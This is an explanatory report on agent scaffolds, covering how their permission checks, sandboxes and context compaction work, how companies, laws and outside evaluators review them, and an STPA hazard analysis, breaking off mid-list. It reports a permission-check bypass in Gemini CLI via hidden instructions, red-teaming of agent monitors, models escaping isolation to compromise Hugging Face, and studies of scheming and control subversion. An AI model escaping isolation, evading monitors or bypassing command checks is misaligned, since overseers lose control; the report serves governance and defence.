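# Agent Scaffolds as Safety-Critical Code: How AI Companies Review, Configure, Test and Audit the Software Around Their Models

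## What an agent scaffold is and how it works

An agent scaffold is the software around a language model that turns it into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and using online services instead of only answering questions. The scaffold supplies the model's instructions, keeps a record of what has happened, carries out the actions the model requests and blocks those its rules forbid. Two widely used examples are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI. Developers install these scaffolds on their own computers, and each one exchanges text with a model that runs on the company's servers.

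A model affects the world only through its scaffold. An error in this ordinary code can therefore permit an action that neither the company nor the user meant to allow, no matter how carefully the company trained and tested the model.

A model takes in text and produces text. Its weights, usually billions of numbers fixed by training, determine what text comes out. A bare model has no memory from one call to the next, and it can request a tool but cannot operate one, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The scaffold supplies these missing functions. At each step it assembles the context, which is all the text the model sees, and trims it when it grows too long. The scaffold puts the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, near the top of the context, before every conversation.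 To act, the model produces a tool call, a request in a fixed format for the scaffold to run a command, read a file or use a service. Many scaffolds carry out these requests in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent's actions can reach, for example by cutting off the network. Configuration means the settings that change all this behaviour without changing the program code: permissions, network access, feature switches and the prompts themselves.

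Many sources call the scaffold a "harness", and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. Other writers distinguish parts of this software in different ways. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the model's instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the layer that calls the model and determines when to stop. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, counts everything except the model as harness, then splits it into a part the vendor builds in and an outer part that users add for their own projects. An error in any of these parts can do the same damage, so "scaffold" can stand for all the software that is not the model.

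An evaluation harness is separate from the scaffold, which wraps a model so that it can act. The harness gives the finished agent tasks, records each step and grades the result. As Anthropic points out, a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and scaffold together. This is why Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a public leaderboard, lists the scaffold in its own column beside the model.

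### One turn, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clear old build files out of a project but keep the `releases` folder. The description below covers one turn, which is the work between a user's message and the agent's final reply. Its outline comes from *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of how Codex works. Most other coding agents follow this outline closely.

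1. The scaffold assembles the context. Codex sends instructions written for the particular model, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user's files, the current folder and, last, the request itself.
2. The model replies, either with a message for the user or with a tool call. Here it proposes a shell command that deletes the folder `build/old`. Nothing has happened yet, because the reply is only text.
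3. The scaffold checks permission. Codex has written rules that sort commands into those it allows, those it must ask about and those it forbids. Claude Code's manual mode asks the user before every file edit and shell command. In its auto mode, now the starting mode for most interactive sessions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.
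4. The scaffold runs the command, if possible inside a sandbox.
5. The scaffold records the result. It appends the command and its output to the context and calls the model again. The model has no other way of learning whether the deletion worked.
6. The scaffold trims the history when it has to. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text per call, and a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. Past a set threshold Codex replaces the conversation with a much shorter stand-in, a step known as compaction.
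7. The scaffold decides whether to continue. Another tool call sends it round again, and an ordinary message to the user ends the turn. Many scaffolds add limits of their own. Google's Gemini CLI, for instance, stops after 100 turns by default, or after five identical tool calls.

### The parts of a scaffold

Two studies from 2026 examined the source code of agent scaffolds. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares thirteen open-source coding agents along twelve dimensions in three layers: how the agent chooses its next step, how it interacts with code and machines, and how it manages memory and models. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines eleven systems as they stood in July, including the flagship agents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source, so the study used a copy that had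 leaked in March, and the current product may differ.

Barbaste and colleagues found that all eleven take a position on the same seven subsystems, even if the position is to leave one out.

| Subsystem | What it does | Smallest form | Largest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with actions, handles failures, decides when to stop | mini-SWE-agent: a plain loop over one tool | OpenHands: a permanent log of every event, with actions in parallel |
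| Model connection | Builds the prompt and talks to the model's provider | mini-SWE-agent: one library call, one template | Hermes: five connection methods, 29 provider profiles |
| Tools and actions | Defines and carries out what the agent can do | mini-SWE-agent: the shell only | Claude Code: 43 tools, some of which load only on demand; Codex: tool calls in the form of small programs |
| Memory and context | Rations the context window, keeps knowledge between sessions | mini-SWE-agent: the full history, never trimmed | Codex: an agent that maintains notes across sessions; Gemini CLI: condensation of the history in several stages |
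| Safety and permissions | Decides what runs, what needs approval and what is off limits; isolates execution | mini-SWE-agent: limits on cost and steps | Codex: written rules, a second model that reviews approvals, a sandbox on three operating systems |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates further agents | Aider: none, by design | Claude Code: agents that start agents of their own; one layer up, Omnigent: a coordinator for several vendors' scaffolds |
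| Extensibility | Lets users add capabilities | mini-SWE-agent: parts a programmer can swap | Pi: almost everything is an add-on; Codex: plugins from a marketplace |

Designs vary widely within this common structure. Rombaut found that the number of tools ranges from zero to 37. In Aider, which has none, the user picks the files and the model writes its edits as text. Rombaut also counted seven ways of keeping the context within its limit, and eleven of the thirteen agents combine several kinds of loop. The agents are most alike where outside constraints leave little choice. Every agent that lets the model choose its own actions gives it some way to read, search, edit and execute.

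Agents differ more in how they isolate commands. Five of Rombaut's thirteen agents run commands inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files, and three run them directly on the user's machine. In the July study, five of eleven had no built-in sandbox. Pi's developers left one out deliberately, arguing that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The two studies disagree about Gemini CLI, which Rombaut lists among the agents with no isolation, while Barbaste and colleagues describe sandboxing on three operating systems. The most likely explanation is that Rombaut counted what runs by default and Barbaste and colleagues counted what a user can switch on. If so, whether Gemini CLI is isolated depends on its configuration.

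### A hundred lines and a million

Most entries in the "smallest" column are mini-SWE-agent, a research tool. The academic team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, built it to see how far a model could get with almost no software around it. Its loop checks the limits on cost and steps, sends the whole message list to the model, runs the shell command the model returns, appends the output and repeats until it reaches an exit message. By default, it runs commands without a permission check. If the history outgrows the context window, the run crashes.

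The well-known figure of 100 lines for mini-swe-agent covers only the central agent class. According to the README, the environment, the model connection and the script that starts a run take "a bit more". Barbaste and colleagues put the whole source tree at about 5,000 lines. Codex has about 1.1 million lines, and Claude Code has roughly half a million.

Despite that difference in size, the scaffolds' scores on the benchmark are surprisingly close. SWE-bench announced in July 2025 that mini-SWE-agent had solved 65% of the tasks in the benchmark's human-checked version, and the figure later passed 74% with a newer model. Barbaste and colleagues report spring 2026 scores of 77.6% for OpenHands, 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex. These runs used different models, so they cannot rank the scaffolds, but they do show that a very small scaffold is enough to solve this kind of task.

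The rest of the code is mostly for things the benchmark does not measure: safety, error recovery, cost control, extensions and the user interface. About three fifths of OpenCode's code, excluding tests, is for its terminal, web and desktop programs and the libraries that connect to them. Codex has more than a hundred thousand lines for connections, plugins and a voice feature. Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, has a 3,200-line module just for approving commands. It includes twelve patterns, such as wiping a disk, that stay blocked even after the user has switched off all other approvals. Even mini-SWE-agent has begun to add such code. Recent versions stop a run that takes too long or in which the model keeps producing malformed replies.

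A scaffold's line count is a poor guide to how much of its code needs close attention, since much of it displays the interface and passes messages. A good benchmark score is also no evidence that the protective code works, because a production scaffold could lose its permission check and still solve just as many tasks.

### Where a coding error could cause harm

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must work correctly for people to be safe, such as railway signals, car brakes and chemical plants. In this field, code is safety-critical if its failure can cause serious harm or disable a protection against it. (The wording varies, and IEC 61508, the field's general international standard, uses the term "safety-related".) The definition covers code that can do harm directly, such as a routine that applies the brakes at the wrong moment, as well as code that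 only protects against harm, such as a routine that opens a relief valve when pressure climbs. A fault in the valve routine can go unnoticed for years because it does no harm until the pressure rises.

Whether code is safety-critical depends on its use. A deletion routine that is harmless in a throwaway container is critical on a hospital's file server. Unlike hardware, software does not wear out, so a fault is present from the day someone writes it, in every copy of that version, and the same conditions will trigger it each time.

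Much of a scaffold's protective code consists of guards. In the clean-up task above, a programmer's mistake in any of at least four places could cause the developer to lose the `releases` folder, or worse.

The permission check comes first, and it has to interpret a command exactly as the shell will. A rule that approves deletions inside `build` by checking only how a command begins would miss a second command added after a semicolon, or a path that leads back out of the folder. Hermes therefore undoes common ways of disguising a command before comparing it with a list of dangerous patterns, and OpenCode parses each command with a grammar of the shell language. The check itself can also fail. The model that reviews approvals in Codex "fails closed", meaning that the scaffold denies the request if the model times out or returns unusable output. One wrong default in the error handling would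 approve the request instead. Sometimes the check is missing altogether. The description of OpenCode's editing tool states that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that enforces this.

If a bad command gets past the check, the sandbox limits what it can reach. A mistake in the list of writable folders removes that limit, and so does misunderstanding what the sandbox covers. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool Codex provides, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Protections can also depend on each other. Hermes skips its dangerous-command check when commands run in a container, because it assumes the container is enough protection, but restores the check if the container can access folders on the host machine. An error in that condition would remove both protections.

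Memory trimming can remove instructions the model needs, and it is easy to overlook because it seems routine. The developer mentioned `releases` at the start, and the scaffold may compact the conversation before a long job is done. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's summaries may lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation, and advises users to put lasting rules in a project file. Mistral's agent adds the user's earlier messages back alongside the summary. If a bug dropped them, the model could delete the folder while working correctly from the text it had. The model's reply can also lose text if it hits the length limit in the middle of a command. A command to delete `build/old` could lose its last few characters and become a valid command to delete `build`. Pi does not run any tool call from a reply cut short this way.

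The last part of a scaffold is its stop conditions. They should let the loop run until the job is done, but end it if the agent keeps repeating its mistakes at the user's expense. Developers disagree about how much protection this requires. OpenCode asks the user what to do after three identical tool calls. Hermes can halt after eight identical failures, but this is off by default. Pi deliberately sets no limit on the number of steps. Users can also stop the loop themselves. When someone cancels a task in Claude Code, the main agent has to pass the cancellation to every helper it has started. A helper that missed the signal would continue its work, such as deleting files.

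## Who checks model weights and who checks scaffolds today

A second person who reviews a scaffold can catch a faulty permission check or a missing line in a sandbox's settings. AI companies, governments and specialist evaluators have spent several years arranging for outsiders to examine models. They have done much less of this for scaffolds, though some have been at least partly audited. The table below compares the checks on models and scaffolds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies whose coding agents have come up most so far.

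| | Model weights | Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | Companies test major models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and give some outsiders early copies | Takes part in every agent test, though often the evaluator's own scaffold and not the product's |
| Protection against theft | A central aim of all three companies' safety frameworks | Seldom an issue: OpenAI and Google publish their coding agents' source, Anthropic does not |
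| Public documentation | A system card for each major model, plus risk reports at Anthropic | User manuals, open code for two of the three, a few safety documents about particular agents |
| Access for outside evaluators | Unreleased models, raw reasoning, training and monitoring records, under contract | Anyone can read the open code; a few evaluators have seen internal code, mainly for monitoring |
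| Legal duty | Laws in California, New York and Illinois and an EU code address developers of large models | No frontier AI duty of its own; general product-security law may apply |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory above a high threshold of harm | Mandatory only if the harm passes the same threshold; otherwise voluntary |

### What the companies promise to protect

Each of the three companies publishes a safety framework, a document that explains which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) was an early example and reached version 3.3 in May 2026. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. All three start from the model. The company measures what a model can do, compares the result with a threshold and applies the corresponding safeguards. The frameworks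 emphasize theft because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. For this reason, Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each capability threshold, graded by how capable an attacker it should keep out.

Under the security plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, an employee who needs the model weights should get only temporary access, after giving a reason, confirming on a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for hidden surveillance equipment. Some items would incidentally cover scaffold code, such as an inventory of all software used in development and deployment, and scans of every outside package. But the stated purpose of mandatory code review in the plans is to stop anyone from holding permanent access to the weights. No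 item concerns whether an agent's permission check works, though Anthropic wrote the list four months before it released Claude Code.

Anthropic's more recent *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated in October 2026, has the same emphasis. It sets goals for hardening internal systems against attacks on weights and training, keeping central records of all critical AI development, and automatically investigating misuse. In one project, engineers built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, they began to cryptographically sign all internal traffic to and from models, which caught one rare and harmless fault. The public roadmap has no matching goal for scaffolds, such as checking that the permission code running today is the code somebody reviewed. Anthropic redacts the public version, so the full text may include such a goal, but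 only the company's staff, its board and the trust that oversees it can see that text.

Companies have reasonable grounds for guarding weights more closely than scaffolds. They can't recall stolen weights, but they can often repair a scaffold within days. A thief would also gain little from scaffold code, since OpenAI and Google give theirs away and Claude Code's has already leaked. These are reasons to spend less on keeping scaffolds secret, but not to check them less carefully, because the danger with a scaffold is that it contains a fault or that someone has tampered with it.

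### The scaffold as test equipment

Company frameworks that mention scaffolds usually treat them as equipment for testing models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for capability tests with the best scaffolds available, so that the company does not underestimate what an attacker could get a model to do. OpenAI's later guidance on outside evaluations explains that the harness affects how a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* therefore lists the harness among the details an evaluation report should disclose, along with tool access, available resources and checks on the results.

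Testing an agent also tests a scaffold, because an agent can't run without one. How useful the results are for judging a product depends first on whether the evaluator used that product's scaffold. Many evaluators use their own to keep comparisons between models fair. The SWE-bench team built mini-SWE-agent for this kind of research, and by default it has no permission check, so its scores don't measure the permission checks in Claude Code or Codex.

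Even a test of the real product can miss faults in its guards, because a broken permission check gives the same result as a working one until the model proposes a command that should be blocked. Better-behaved models make these faults harder to find because they propose such commands less often.

Outside evaluators have mostly studied the model too. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given some of them early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, they looked at long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently such tests often used only the final version of a model, shortly before its public launch. It argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. One example is whether a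 company's monitors cover every place where the model is running, which a tester who receives only the model cannot check.

Public documentation is similarly uneven. Companies usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested a model and what they found. Some cards also cover the scaffold. OpenAI's September 2025 card for GPT-5-Codex separates protections trained into the model from protections in the product, which include sandboxing and configurable network access. Readers can learn from this which protections exist, but not how often they fail.

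Academic researchers published the broadest survey, the 2025 AI Agent Index, in February 2026. It covers 30 widely used agents. For 25 of them, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information on third-party testing. Among the 13 most autonomous agents, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from the three companies in the table, so those companies' scaffolds are among the better documented. A company that buys an agent from a smaller vendor will probably find less documentation.

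*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University policy report on the software around agents, describes what fuller documentation would contain. An institution that runs an agent would record which tools the agent has, which actions need approval, what its credentials give it access to, how the scaffold compacts the context, what happens after an interruption and how long logs are kept. Most of these are settings an administrator could look up in an afternoon. Several of them control whether the guards from the clean-up example are switched on.

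### What the laws attach to

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework covering topics including the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks from using their own models internally. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. A new version of Codex or Claude Code around an existing model does not by itself require a report.

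SB 53 does not name scaffolds, but it requires a large developer's framework to address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight. Much of that oversight is code around the model, such as permission checks, logs and monitors. A developer could hardly explain the risk seriously without describing this code, although a short, general paragraph might satisfy the law.

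The duty to report incidents starts at a high level of harm. California requires a report within 15 days of a "critical safety incident", and the definition has four branches:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals the weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single event;
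- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

If a bug in a permission check lets an agent wipe a customer's files, California does not require the developer to report it unless someone is hurt or the damage is enormous. Theft of the weights alone would not have to be reported either.

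Below the threshold, the public depends on what companies choose to disclose, which is sometimes a good deal. OpenAI, for example, described hacking tests in which a fault in the setup around its models, a misconfigured environment, gave them internet access. One model then broke into a real website that it treated as part of the exercise.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach. From January 2027, developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Like California's, these duties concern frontier models and their developers, with no separate category for scaffolds. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison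 Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Of the three state laws, it is the most likely to lead to outside review of scaffold code, but that will depend on what the auditors must examine. If they mainly compare a company's conduct with its own published framework, and the framework is about models, they could finish the audit without reviewing the scaffold's code.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives model developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and excludes "AI systems", the Act's term for finished products. Under the code, developers should still consider the software that others may build around their model, because that software can change how well the safeguards work. Unlike SB 53, the code also mentions scaffolding. The scaffold and tools used to test a model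 should match those of the expected use, so the scaffold is again a condition of the test. The code's rules on incidents are broader than California's. Reporting deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Developers must report theft of weights even if nobody gets hurt. An agent that wiped a hospital's file server could well fall under these rules, whichever part of the system was at fault.

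OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both California's law and the EU code. It is organised around four kinds of harm: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A faulty scaffold could contribute to at least cyberattacks and loss of control, but under this arrangement it gets attention only if someone at the company has already identified it as a route to one of the four harms.

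Ordinary software law may matter more. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software sold in the Union, and this appears to include coding agents that customers install on their computers. Rules due to apply from September 2026 require makers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and wider security requirements follow in December 2027. However, the Act mainly addresses attacks, not plain programming errors such as one that makes a scaffold lose a user's instructions.

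*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* proposes that regulators close this gap by governing the harness in its own right and requiring assurance of it in public procurement, with stricter requirements where the risks are higher. It argues that assessing the model alone is not enough to judge the agent people will use, because a strong model can fail in a poor harness and a modest one can be dependable in a good harness.

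A general law on scaffolds would be hard to write because it would have to define which software counts. Lawmakers can identify frontier models by the computation used to train them, but scaffolds have no similar measure. A student could write a scaffold with a core as small as mini-SWE-agent's in an afternoon, so the law would have to cover a huge number of small programs or draw an arbitrary line. Procurement avoids most of this problem, because a public body buying one agent for one purpose knows exactly which scaffold it wants evidence about.

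### What outside evaluators may see

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside the company, an arrangement called embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the governance institute GovAI, recommends that such assessments cover at least three areas: the monitoring of agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions of those agents, and the alignment of the models. Monitoring and permissions are part of the software around the model. The paper also recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter.

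In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. METR publishes its own risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive material. Many Anthropic employees can presumably read Claude Code's source, so METR's team might be able to as well. But Anthropic presents the arrangement as a way to assess risk, and access to the code would not mean that METR reviews it.

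METR has so far used its time inside Anthropic to study other questions. In November it published an estimate of how fast the company's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators held about fifteen interviews, studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. A public report on scaffold code might need even more redaction, since a precise description of a weak permission check also explains how to get past it.

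Anthropic's second evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialists will test models, their alignment and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it introduces in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the general terms, which give assessors some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. The terms list "source code" among these resources. The individual assignments are narrower, according to Mowshowitz's quotations, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's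 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Models at several stages of training, training data, test results, monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |
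| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further study of monitoring, agreed in outline | Models from that run, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |

None of the four assignments focuses on the code of Codex or any other scaffold, though METR's planned study of monitoring comes closest. An assessor could still ask for more. In Transluce's six-week pilot, OpenAI decides on such requests, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This rule takes little effort to follow and is useful because outsiders would at least find out if an assessor asked to read a permission check and OpenAI declined.

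OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers object that the programme falls far short of that. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI has kept internal, and Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices but considers the programme a step back from the promise.

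The closest thing to a scaffold audit at either company took place earlier and attracted less notice. Rein and Kaufman, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks in July and August testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misbehaviour (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). They had access to the company's internal codebase and documentation and to the monitor's prompts and configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to know what share of the agents' activity the monitor covers and whether an agent could switch it off. These are questions about code and settings that no test of a model could have answered. METR (2026) had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in the spring. In both cases the outside testers found vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about.

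These exercises examined monitoring, which is only part of the protective software, and concerned agents that the companies use internally. They do not cover the permission checks and sandboxes in the products that customers install. They do show that a company can let outsiders see its code and configuration for a few weeks and learn something from it. Google has taken part in a lighter form of scrutiny. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they use and monitor agents.

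### Open code, bug reports and bounties

Anyone can read the source code of Codex and Gemini CLI without a contract, because OpenAI and Google publish it. Rombaut and Barbaste and colleagues could therefore compare how these agents isolate commands from the code itself. Security researchers also search the code for vulnerabilities, and they find them. In June 2025, two days after Google released Gemini CLI, the security firm Tracebit found a flaw in its permission check. Once a user had approved a harmless search command, the scaffold approved anything that began with the same word, including a second command added after a semicolon. An attacker could hide instructions in a project's files that exploited this flaw to steal the user's passwords. Google fixed it the following month.

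That outside check of safety-critical scaffold code led to a finding and a repair, so "unaudited" is a poor description of software that gets this kind of attention. But such checks are irregular, because no outsider has a duty to read any particular line of Codex. Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed passwords and keys across much of the web, went unnoticed for two years in OpenSSL, an open-source library that a large share of the world's servers relied on, even though anyone could read the code. Publication also lets outsiders check only the code that a company chooses to release. Companies generally keep private the scaffolds they build for their own staff and the parts of a product that run on their servers.

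Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws. Google's programme for its AI products, launched in October 2025, pays for attacks that make an AI system take harmful actions on a user's account or data. Many of the AI companies' bounties instead cover models and their filters. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bounties against the classifiers that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then ran an automated attacker against the same targets. Anthropic reports that the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other, and that it took a day or two where the bounties had taken weeks or months. A command parser should be an easier target for an automated attacker than a classifier, because it gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute to query.

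Bounties reward hunters for finding flaws an attacker could exploit, so they also leave out faults that do harm without an attacker. For example, a scaffold might drop the user's instruction to keep the `releases` folder when it compacts the context, and the agent might then delete the folder. There is usually no reward for reporting such a fault.

### Unpublished audits and missing ones

None of the three companies appears to have published an outside audit of its coding agent's source code. They could, since companies have published such audits of other software around their models. The security firm NCC Group (2025) examined Google's Private AI Compute, which is meant to keep users' data private while a model in the cloud processes it. Google supplied documentation and pointers into the code. The report lists the faults the reviewers found, including one that might help reveal users' identities,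 and names the components they could not cover fully. For Meta, NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days examining the system that summarises WhatsApp messages, from its overall design to details of its implementation. In both cases the company had made a privacy promise that users could not verify themselves, and a promise that an agent will not run forbidden commands is equally hard for users to verify.

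The scaffolds may still have been audited in private. The report on OpenAI's monitoring runs to 61 pages and the one on Anthropic's to 26, and the public has seen neither in full. Anthropic's 2024 plans included outside penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission and normally report only to the owner. Both companies also undergo SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants check that a firm follows its own security procedures and customers can read the result in confidence. Such an examination can confirm that engineers review each other's changes, but it will not reveal a bug such as a permission check that misreads a semicolon. The companies' own checks before a release may be thorough, but they are also mostly hidden from the public.

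A private audit that leads to a repair protects a user's files as well as a published one does. But it is of little help to a hospital deciding whether to give an agent access to its file server, because the hospital cannot tell which parts of the scaffold the auditors examined or which of the faults they found are still there.

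## Deciding which parts of a scaffold are safety-critical

A scaffold as large as Codex has too much code for anyone to check all of it equally closely. To choose what to check most closely, safety engineers decide which losses would be unacceptable, work backwards to find the parts of the system that could cause them, and grade those parts by how bad the result would be.

### Listing the parts and drawing the boundary

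An inventory of a scaffold can start at the model and list everything that adds to or trims its context, then everything that handles its replies. The passwords and access keys that the tools use need entries too. So do prompts, because changing a sentence can alter an agent's behaviour as much as changing code can. This includes prompts users never see, such as the one that asks a model to summarise the conversation. The model that writes the summary needs its own entry, since it is not always the one that carries out the agent's main task.

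*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling each tool with what it can do (read, write or execute), whether its data is confidential and whether anyone has verified its output. It also proposes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, require these labels. The protocol's current annotations are few and optional, so a scaffold cannot rely on them. Each item in the inventory also needs a version and an owner. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies hazard analysis to an AI tool for safety engineers, describes hazards such as a model call that nobody logs and governing rules that change between runs. An inventory without versions would not show that the rules had changed.

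The next step is to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the standard guide to the method described below, recommends including the parts that the designers have some control over. An AI company controls the model, the scaffold and its own servers. A hospital that installs the same agent controls only the settings, access keys, network and choice of version, so it will draw a different boundary. Third-party packages belong inside the company's boundary because the company chose them and decides when to update them. Infrastructure that several teams share is easy to leave out, but it also belongs inside the boundary if it is near an agent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models escaped isolation during security tests in July 2026 through shared infrastructure, including a third-party package service, and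 then compromised Hugging Face's systems.

### STPA, step by step

Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that engineers use in aviation and for self-driving cars. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, whereas many older methods look for components that could break. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that control can fail even when every component works properly. This makes STPA a good fit for software, where problems often occur even though the program runs exactly as written.

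Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to repair the checkout page and tells it never to deploy new code to the live site without asking. The job takes all afternoon, and the scaffold compacts the conversation twice.

The analysis starts with losses, meaning anything the people involved find unacceptable to lose. The shop might list customers' money and personal data, and a day's sales.

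A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of a nuclear power plant, where the hazard is the release of radioactive material, which engineers can control, unlike the wind. The shop has at least two hazards: the live site is running code that the developer has not approved, or code with a known fault. "The agent forgets the rule" is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint. For the first, unapproved code must not run on the live site, and if it does, the shop must detect it and restore the old version.

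The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The developer instructs the agent, the agent runs the deployment script, and the script changes the site. Test results and messages go back up the chain. Every controller acts on a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls. A language model's picture of the current job comes almost entirely from its context, and the scaffold's memory component rewrites that context. The diagram should therefore include the memory component, between the developer's instruction and the agent. An ordinary architecture diagram would probably show it as a utility with no connection to the live site.

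The analysts then take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| | The agent's deploy command | The scaffold's compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent does not deploy an approved repair while the site has a known fault | The scaffold does not compact, and the session crashes partway through a repair |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The agent deploys a version the developer has not approved | The scaffold drops the only copy of a rule |
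| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent deploys an approved version before the tests finish | The scaffold compacts between the agent's question and the developer's "yes", so the model no longer knows what the developer agreed to |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The deployment stops after updating half the servers | Does not apply, because compaction is a single step |

Each entry should describe the actual circumstances. "The agent deploys a version the developer has not approved" is correct, but "the agent deploys because it thinks it has approval" is not, because it includes a cause. An entry belongs on the list even if a safeguard exists, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard also fails.

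Finally, the analysts look for causes. A controller may follow a bad rule or obey a bad command from above. It may misjudge the state of what it controls because information was wrong, misread, late or missing. A correct command can also go wrong on its way to the thing being controlled. In the shop, the developer might have approved a different version, or the model might have read the rule and ignored it. The memory component might also have removed the rule, which the developer typed only once, at the start. In that case, the summary correctly recorded that the checkout page now works and that the repair is ready to ship, so the model shipped it.

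Several requirements follow:

- The scaffold stores the developer's prohibitions separately and adds them back, word for word, after every compaction.
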